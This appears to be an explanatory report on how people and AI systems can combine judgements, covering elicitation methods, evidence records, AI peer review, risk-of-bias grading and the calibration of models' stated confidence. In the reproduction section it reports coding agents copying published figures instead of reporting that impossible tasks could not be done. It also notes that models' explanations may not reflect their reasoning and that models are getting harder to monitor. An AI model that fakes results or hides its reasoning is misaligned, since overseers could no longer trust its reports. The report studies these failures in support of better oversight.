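| Evidence for every option | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

The third group had the best Brier score and took no longer than the others. But the researchers had picked the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Showing evidence for every option lowered the share of correct answers by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right, and raised it by at most 20.6 points when the model was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, a plain recommendation would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The design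 also fails when the evidence is misleading. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high.

The advantage in accuracy did not reappear in a later experiment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received one. Recommendations lowered how much evidence people needed before saying yes, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but participants without AI help leaned strongly towards saying no, so needing less evidence was not clearly a mistake.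 It did change which errors people made, which matters when, for example, a false accusation is worse than a missed suspect.

Other work supports parts of the idea. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who could open the source documents beside an AI system's claim judged the claim well regardless of the explanation that came with it. They relied less on the AI's advice when they used the documents, though they chose when to use them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that weighing several options takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models argue for and against each hypothesis, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.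 For now, the design looks most useful when the AI system is not clearly the better judge and the person has their own evidence to add.

### Delphi and IDEA

Structured expert elicitation, a set of methods for obtaining estimates from experts, has used private first judgements for decades. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed one such method, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts privately write down their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this process until they converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

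IDEA, a newer variant, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. An analyst shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Jiang and colleagues find that 15 minutes of discussion is generally enough for two quantities. Each expert then answers again alone, and the analyst combines these second answers mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses IDEA to estimate risks from AI, doesn't require them to change their first estimates.

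Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, using 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and sea temperatures. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the estimates once the data came in. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Discussion also helped participants clear up questions they had read in different ways.

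Tests with AI participants are more recent. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) gave six clinicians and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 20 items on chronic insomnia, with neither side seeing the other's answers. The model leaned the same way as the clinicians on 95% of the items, though both could still be wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average, but cautions that the simulated experts may have been less diverse.

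Lorenz and Fritz ran a firmer test, because some of their questions had known answers. They asked panels of simulated experts to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Panels run on two leading 2025 models were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Their ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

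On another set of questions, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after reading a summary of the panel's views. They had received no new facts, so the narrower spread did not justify more confidence. Lorenz and Fritz regard the first-round spread and the gap between different models as better signs of uncertainty.

None of these tests scored a mixed panel of people and AI systems against known outcomes. When one person works with one AI system, they can't be anonymous to each other, but they can still follow the rest of IDEA by each making a private estimate, exchanging reasons and then each making a second private estimate.

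### Forecasting in teams of three

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people use a model when nobody prescribes the order of steps. The study placed people in teams of three and analysed 77 participants. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 hybrid teams each had one of four language models. Each team discussed 10 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and each member entered a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the hybrid participants by how they had used the model. "Automators" adopted its answer, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model supplied data.

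| Forecasters | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only teams | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Market | – | 3.5 |

Someone who knew nothing could score 25 by answering 50% every time, and the validators did worse. They had formed a view before consulting the model, as a human-first procedure requires, but then used the model to confirm it. The paper describes the cyborgs as matching or beating the market, although their error was slightly larger than the market's.

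Among hybrid participants, general cognitive ability did not predict accuracy. People who scored higher on perspective-taking, the habit of seeing things from another's point of view, made somewhat smaller errors (correlation −0.32, p = 0.04). Curiosity and intellectual humility were also associated with smaller errors, but not significantly. In human-only teams, all of these traits predicted accuracy, humility most strongly.

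These results justify a larger trial but little else. With five traits tested, one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. The nine cyborgs may have come from as few as three teams. Teammates talked to each other and answered the same questions, but the analysis treats the nine as separate cases. Ming also sorted people into styles afterwards, so people who were already good forecasters may have been more likely to work like cyborgs. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a replication that assigns styles where possible.

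### Signs of failure

The validators' mistake often begins with the prompt. "The bearing is worn, isn't it?" shows the AI system which answer the user expects. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review, argues that people often approach language models with a conclusion in mind, phrase their questions to suit it, and receive agreement that feels like independent confirmation. Users can remove the most obvious cue by pasting in the agreed question, the full list of hypotheses and the evidence without hinting at which hypothesis they favour.

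The same review describes people who stop looking as soon as a fluent answer appears. On the production line, the engineer might accept a well-written paragraph about bearing wear that never mentions the sensor. Requiring a probability for every hypothesis on the list makes that omission easy to see.

A person's first judgement looks the same on paper whether they wrote it before or after the AI system replied. Software can prevent late entries by locking the person's judgement before showing the AI's. Without such software, the team can compare the time of the person's entry with the time of the AI's first reply and, if the entry came later, count the two judgements as one opinion.

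## Assessing the evidence together

The engineer's 57% and the AI system's 47% both rest partly on the same vibration reading, but the two parties can't tell this from the numbers alone. They need to compare the evidence behind their probabilities. They can use an evidence record, which is a written list of the evidence each party used, with the source and strength of each item and who has seen it.

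### The evidence record

An invented record for the production line might look like this.

| | Vibration reading | Inspection | Maintenance logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Vibration at the main bearing is above its normal range | The bearing grease contains metal flakes | The bearing is overdue for replacement |
| **Source** | Sensor 4, 8:40 on 3 March | Engineer's note and photograph, 8:50 | Log entry of 12 January, with a link |
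| **How it was obtained** | Automatic reading | Engineer took one sample | AI system searched all entries for this machine |
| **Who has seen it** | Both | Engineer | AI system |
| **Reliability** | One in five sensors of this type sticks on a high reading | Experienced engineer, no second opinion | No entries after January |
| **Likelihood ratio for a fault** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **What would change the assessment** | A test with a hand-held meter | A laboratory test of the grease | An invoice for a new bearing |

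The claim should describe what someone observed. "The grease contains metal flakes" is better than "the bearing is failing", because the AI system can accept that the flakes are there and still question what they mean. The source has to be precise enough that the other party can open it. The third line matters because the search method affects what turns up. If the AI system had searched the logs only for "bearing problem", it would have missed an entry saying that the bearing was fine.

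Reliability can greatly change the likelihood ratio. Suppose a working sensor reads high on 95% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones, which gives a ratio of 19. A stuck sensor always reads high. If one sensor in five is stuck, a high reading appears on 0.8 × 95% + 20% = 96% of faulty machines and 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24% of sound ones, so the ratio falls to 4. The ratio of 4 in the record already accounts for stuck sensors, so neither the human nor the AI should discount it again.

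The last line of the record describes a check that could prove the assessment wrong. If a hand-held meter shows that the sensor works, the ratio rises to 19 and the AI system's probability rises from 47% to 81%. If the meter shows that the sensor is stuck, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability falls to 18%.

Few kinds of evidence have a measured likelihood ratio. For the rest, people and AI systems can estimate the ratio and label it as an estimate, or they can use a grade such as "high" or "low", as medical reviewers do.

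### Who should do what

AI systems are already good at **searching** for evidence. Bobrovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used an AI system to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review and found a median of 2 eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the updated analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Cochrane reviewers write down in advance which studies are eligible, so people had already decided what the system should look for.

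Extracted data is hard to check, especially the outcome data a review depends on. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), two people judged whether three older models had extracted items correctly. The two agreed on 90% to 96% of background items but only 76% to 87% of outcome data. A second extraction helps because humans and AI systems both make mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and a human auditor agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both.

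**Checking against the original** often doesn't happen unless somebody requires it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to 12 AI reviewers. The researchers had built one of these, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, could have fetched the same papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% and Claude Code 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. The models could apparently recall enough of that literature to catch many errors without looking it up. Compulsory checks are therefore most useful on subjects where the AI system can recall less of the literature.

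AI systems are best at **spotting errors** that can be checked by calculation. With detailed instructions, Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, partly by writing and running its own checks. When asked for a referee report in one sentence, it wrote no checks and caught 42%. AI reviewers also raise false alarms. For most systems, under 10% of flags on unaltered papers were clearly wrong, but among flags about mathematics, 30% were clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

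Different AI systems miss different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they all caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also increase as a team adds reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The two studies used different papers and errors, so these figures don't show that AI systems are better reviewers than people.

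**Judging relevance** seems to be people's clearest advantage, although the evidence is thin. According to the same review, AI agents that assessed 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Agents in other studies failed to recognise relevant results in sources they could open. On the production line, the AI system could search the logs and recheck the engineer's sums, while the engineer could open the entries it cites and decide whether a breakdown on a similar machine last year is relevant to this one.

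### A randomised trial with 288 researchers

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of people and AI assessing evidence together, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result depends on choices made in the original analysis).

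Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (researchers) | 33 (92) | 35 (93) | 35 (103) |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
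| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most tasks, but found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims). After adjusting for team composition and event, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the difference at about one major error per team (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors were not significant.

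The trial provides good evidence that ChatGPT did not help the teams find major errors, and weaker evidence that it hindered them. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found more major errors than every other group. In a separate analysis of the share of known errors each team missed, AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI-led teams missed 15 points more than human-only teams, a statistically significant difference.

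Participants' impressions were also unreliable. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup.

Brodeur and colleagues point out that the 37% for AI-led teams is a low estimate of what an AI system could do alone. ChatGPT could run Python, but the original code was in R or Stata, so people had to pass files and error messages back and forth without looking at the material. The papers were also a small, non-random sample, and participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did.

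### What newer agents can reproduce

Newer agents run code themselves and do much better. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two of these agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and completed every task for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right and completed every task for 35.8% of the papers. Brodeur's trial and this one both used results that researchers had already reproduced, but the papers and tasks differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress. It also covers only reproduction, because Alizadeh and colleagues didn't ask the agents to look for coding errors, the task on which human-only teams had done best.

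*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow for reproducing a sample of 384 political science studies. Where the data and code were accessible, the workflow fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers. Reproduction at this scale can support large surveys of the literature.

The agents became less trustworthy when they could see the expected answer. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. Without the published paper, Claude Code and Codex both did so every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, Claude Code responded correctly on only 63% of these tasks and Codex on 90%, because the agents sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they could not compute it.

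With the paper again available, the researchers also told the agents to try different defensible methods and choose the results closest to the paper's. Claude Code scored 70% on the impossible tasks and Codex 60%. Beyond the effect of seeing the paper, the instruction did no visible harm to Claude Code's performance but seems to have worsened Codex's. These percentages are rough because there were only ten such tasks, each run three times, but they still support the rule of judging separately first, even when the AI system is only checking a calculation.

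### Grading evidence in medicine

Reviewers in medicine have long graded evidence by shared written rules. Under one set of rules, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), they rate the certainty of the evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as conflicting results or a risk of bias (flaws in a trial that may have pushed its result in one direction).

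Reviewers assess this risk with a separate tool. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (2026) lists the five areas that the current version, RoB 2, covers: how researchers randomised participants, whether people received the intended treatment, missing data, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Many reviewers still use the older, simpler RoB 1.

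Studies of AI grading usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3 rate the risk of bias in 50 trials with the RoB 2 tool. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. For the overall rating, ChatGPT-o3's kappa was 0.23 with a panel of human reviewers and 0.14 with the original reviewers. The two human groups reached only 0.36 with each other, so the AI system's low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of applying the tool.

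A reader can also use the study's figures to calculate likelihood ratios for the AI system's grades, with the panel's ratings as the reference. ChatGPT-o3 rated 46% of the trials that the panel considered high risk as "high risk", and 31% of the others, a ratio of about 1.5. It was about 3.3 times as likely to rate a trial "low risk" when the panel had done so as when the panel had not. On this evidence, a reviewer should treat the system's "high risk" ratings as a reason to look again and give its "low risk" ratings somewhat more weight.

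Other studies also show how much depends on the tool and the question:

- In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026), four models reached kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 but only 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2.
- In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), models matched Cochrane reviewers' overall RoB 2 ratings in 57.5% or 70% of cases, depending on which of two versions of the question they answered.
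- *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) puts the model's overall agreement with Cochrane reviewers above that between some human reviewers and below the best human figure, about 80%.
- In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026), which covers 1,423 articles, agreement between three models and human raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and whether the studies' measures were valid.
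- In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* (2025), kappa ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across checklist items, although the model never invented content that was missing from a paper. Its errors were errors of judgement.

These studies compare an AI system's ratings with people's. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests people and an AI system working together, using a procedure much like an evidence record. A clinician chooses a passage from a trial report. The AI system gives an RoB 1 rating with an exact supporting quotation, and software checks that the quotation appears in the passage. The system then adds a short explanation. The clinician accepts or corrects the rating, and the software keeps both versions.

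Two clinicians each used the procedure for 161 ratings from 24 trials. The AI system's ratings were right 73.9% of the time for the first clinician and 73.3% for the second, and the clinicians' checks raised these figures to 82.0% and 84.5%. Neither clinician changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but both left more than half of the errors in place (29 of 42 for the first and 25 of 43 for the second).

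The procedure took about 8 hours per clinician, compared with 16 to 18 hours for each of the two experts who set the reference ratings. The saving is hard to interpret because the experts could also consult trial protocols and registers, and they agreed on 93% of ratings before discussion. No clinician worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the AI system made the clinicians more accurate. The first clinician spent 330 of 455 minutes choosing passages. Since AI systems are good at searching, letting them propose passages might save more time than having them propose ratings.

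Organisations that develop systems for grading evidence are preparing for automation. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GRADE Working Group is developing a tool, GRADErater, to rate the certainty of evidence. Another group, writing for the EBHC Conference, is building its own tool but argues that AI cannot yet replace deliberation that takes account of context. Published results call for some caution because *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) concludes that studies in this area rarely describe safeguards that outsiders can verify.

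### Rating news sources

For news reports, the reliability line of the record can draw on organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff rate outlets by published criteria. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with those of three older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, for 2,302 outlets. Each model labelled the outlets reliable or unreliable based on the text of their homepages.

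The models recognised 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of these unreliable. GPT-4o mini's "unreliable" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of less than 3 (at most 0.97/0.33), so it is only moderate evidence that NewsGuard would agree. The models also disagreed about outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places in the middle. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, and Gemini about half.

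All three models were more likely to mislabel a reliable outlet as unreliable if it leaned right than if it was in the centre or leaned left. A team that used these labels to filter its sources would therefore lose good evidence from right-leaning outlets more often than from others. The models are out of date, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but anyone who relies on a newer model's ratings should check for the same pattern.

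An outlet's rating is also weak evidence about any single report, since an unreliable outlet can publish a true story. The record should therefore list the outlet's rating under reliability, with a link, and give the report its own likelihood ratio.

### What an AI system's explanation is worth

Loru and colleagues also prompted the models for keywords to justify their ratings. The keywords included features such as neutral language or sensationalism, which suggested that the ratings were based on the page. But when the models were given only the web address, their ratings were almost as close to NewsGuard's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Gemini scored 0.78 without the page and 0.85 with it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may have relied mostly on what they had learned about the outlets in training. An outlet's reputation is real evidence, but it differs from the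 evidence given in the keywords, and part of it may come from the same ratings that the model is supposed to check independently.

An AI system generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

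A source that supports an AI system's answer can be stronger evidence than a convincing explanation, as likelihood ratios show. Suppose the system can convincingly explain 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose also that when someone opens the cited source, it supports 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A supporting source then has a ratio of 3.2. These numbers are invented, but they fit the earlier finding that people who could open the source documents judged an AI system's claims well whatever explanation came with them.

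A calculation that people can rerun is easier to check, just as a source they can open is. Zubeldia and colleagues make this point about two AI reviewers that catch the same number of numerical errors. If one ran a script, anyone can inspect and rerun it, but if the other only stated that a number was wrong, checking the claim means redoing the work.

A genuine quotation does not prove that the conclusion follows from it. In Li's study, every quotation occurred in the passage the clinician had chosen, yet about a quarter of the AI system's ratings were wrong. The person still has to check whether the quotation supports the rating and whether another part of the document contradicts it. An explanation can help by showing where to look, and it may be more useful when people later learn whether the answer was right. The explanation belongs in the evidence record as a comment beside the evidence,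 without its own likelihood ratio.

### Signs of failure

A record can look complete even though nobody has opened the sources it cites. The researchers learned from logs of Claude Code's actions that it had failed to fetch papers. A team can ask for a similar trace, such as the exact quotation, the page and the time someone opened the document. If neither the AI system nor the engineer has opened a source, the team should note this in the record and treat the claim only as something one of them remembers.

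Several sources may also have a single origin. Five news stories may repeat one press release, and several articles may report the same clinical trial. Li and colleagues grouped publications from the same trial by matching titles, registration numbers and similar details. On the production line, a log entry reading "high vibration, 3 March" might seem to confirm the sensor's reading when the monitoring software had copied that reading into the log. The team can find such copies by tracing each item back to the first observation, then enter them as one piece of evidence so that double counting doesn't distort the combined probability.

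Missing contrary evidence is the hardest failure to notice because nothing looks wrong. In Litvak's test, every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. People can overlook omissions too, so before searching for contrary evidence, each party should write down what it would expect to find if the claim were false. For instance, if the machine were sound, other machines under the same heavy load might also be vibrating. Each party should then record the search and where it looked, even if it found nothing, so that the other can tell an empty result from a search that nobody made.

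## Stating uncertainty so that the other party can use it

An evidence record lets the engineer and the AI system see what evidence each has used. They must also report how sure they are, and some forms of report are easier to use than others. Before it learns of the inspection, the AI system on the production line could report its view in any of these forms.

| Form | Example | What the engineer can do with it |
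|---|---|---|
| Words | "A fault is about as likely as not" | Get a rough idea |
| Single probability | "47%" | Convert it to odds, and score it later |
| Range | "18% if the sensor is stuck, 81% if it works" | See how far the estimate could move, and why |
| Prediction set | "A bearing fault or a misreading sensor" | Decide what to check first |
| Statement of what is not known | "The logs have no entries after January" | Supply the missing fact |

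A single probability is the easiest to calculate with, but it can hide how much one missing fact would change it. For example, 47% on its own looks like a coin toss, but testing the sensor would move it to 81% or 18%. So the most useful report gives the probability first, then the missing fact that would change it most.

### Words with fixed ranges

Some organisations assign a numerical range to each probability word. US intelligence agencies use the ranges in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses its own ranges.

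| US intelligence | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

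The engineer's 57% is "likely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. Even within one scale, a word covers too wide a range of odds to use in Bayes' rule. "Likely" means odds between 1.2 and 4 in an intelligence report, and anything above about 2 in an IPCC report.

Both organisations also rate confidence in the evidence separately from the probability of the event. The directive tells analysts not to put the two in the same sentence, because readers could take "high confidence" to mean "high probability".

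Readers follow these scales only loosely. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that lay readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the term.

The phrases AI systems use to express confidence have no official meaning. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had a language model write answers at varying levels of confidence in seven languages. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express. Their ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average. Japanese readers rated the most confident phrases lower than most other readers did, while Italian and Hindi readers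 rated the least confident phrases higher. The model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves. Either way, a team is safer exchanging numbers, adding words if useful.

### Where a language model's probability comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model then writes "80%" the same way it writes any other text.

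A second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

The third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If it answers "bearing fault" in 7 of 10 runs, its confidence in that answer is 70%. Answers that differ only in wording have to count as the same answer.

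These methods can give very different results for the same model. Terranova and colleagues compared them on multiple-choice questions, using 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by counted answers and then verbal hedges. Stated percentages were the worst, and tended to be multiples of five. In a smaller test without answer options, token probabilities did slightly worse than hedges.

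Training helps to explain the pattern. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that counted answers are well calibrated in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Suppose such a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better by giving that answer less often, so training tends to close the gap. The calibration breaks down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, or when the model reasons step by step before answering. Most people use models that have had this later training and also reason before answering.

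*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%. However, instruction tuning can improve the calibration of stated confidence. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, it did so for both percentages and hedges, though not enough to make percentages the better method.

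The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. This probability averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the prompt reversed which method looked better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of models and question sets. A team that uses token probabilities therefore has to measure them the same way every time.

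### How far to trust a stated percentage

In practice, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, people rely on what a model states and how it behaves, so the calibration of stated percentages matters most to them. Three studies compare average stated confidence with results:

- Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a plan of analysis registered in advance.
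- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 finance and insurance questions to newer models, three times each. The models had either only the relevant documents or a full folder in which they had to find them.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry, then had it try.

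| Test | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Sánchez, GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98% | 83% |
| Sánchez, GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 98% | 79% |
| Sánchez, Fable 5, relevant documents only | 92% | 89% |
| Sánchez, Fable 5, full folder | 88% | 81% |
| Khaitan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Every row shows overconfidence, but the amount varies widely. Sánchez's gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong when they used an unexpected format. The conjectures are an extreme case. Solving nine problems is impressive, but the model's forecasts implied it would solve about 54. The model also chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the study provides no evidence about its forecasts below 50%.

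The best models may be no worse than people at stating uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. One volunteer is too few to represent people in general, but the models varied enough that a team should check the particular model it uses.

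### Correcting a percentage from its track record

Suppose a team looks up 100 past claims that its AI system put at 90% and finds that 75 proved true. The team should read the system's next "90%" as 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

The error would otherwise carry over into later steps. Suppose the engineer has an independent inspection result that the AI system has not seen, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Combining it with the stated 90% gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, while combining it with the corrected 75% gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The chance that the claim is false is nearly three times what the uncorrected figure suggests.

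The correction is more precise when it is based on more past cases. The table shows the range of true rates that fits each record, using a 95% interval.

| Claims put at 90% | Proved true | True rates that fit the record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% |
| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |
| 400 | 300 | 71–79% |

Twenty cases are barely enough to show that 90% is too high. A hundred are enough to show it clearly, but the right odds could still be anywhere from about 2 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1. A large error takes fewer cases to detect. For the 87 conjectures, of which 9 were solved, the plausible range for the true rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the stated 62%.

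These are the numbers needed for a single level of confidence, so a team that also wants to correct "70%" and "80%" needs a separate record for each. Each case must also be a different question. Sánchez's 123 answers per model and condition came from only 41 questions, so they contain less information than answers to 123 different questions would.

A team with a short record can make a smaller correction. For example, it can add ten imaginary claims to the record, nine of them true, to represent the stated 90%. With 15 true claims out of 20, the corrected figure is 24/30, or 80%. With 75 out of 100, it is 84/110, or about 76%, because the imaginary claims matter less as real ones accumulate.

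A shortcut is to apply the same correction to every confidence level. Correcting "90%" to 75% lowers the odds from 9 to 3, which halves the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.10. Halving the log-odds of "80%" would turn it into 67%. But the same factor may not fit every level. When Fable 5 had only the relevant documents, it was right on 95% of the answers it put at 90% or more, and on 65% of the 20 answers it put between 80% and 89%.

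A correction also can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original figures did not. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated every answer at 90% or more. Reading them all as 83% is more accurate but doesn't help anyone decide which to check. The forecasts for the conjectures were far too high, but they were better at separating successes from failures. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. This is only modest evidence that the ranking would hold up elsewhere, because there were so few successes and some were based on the same argument.

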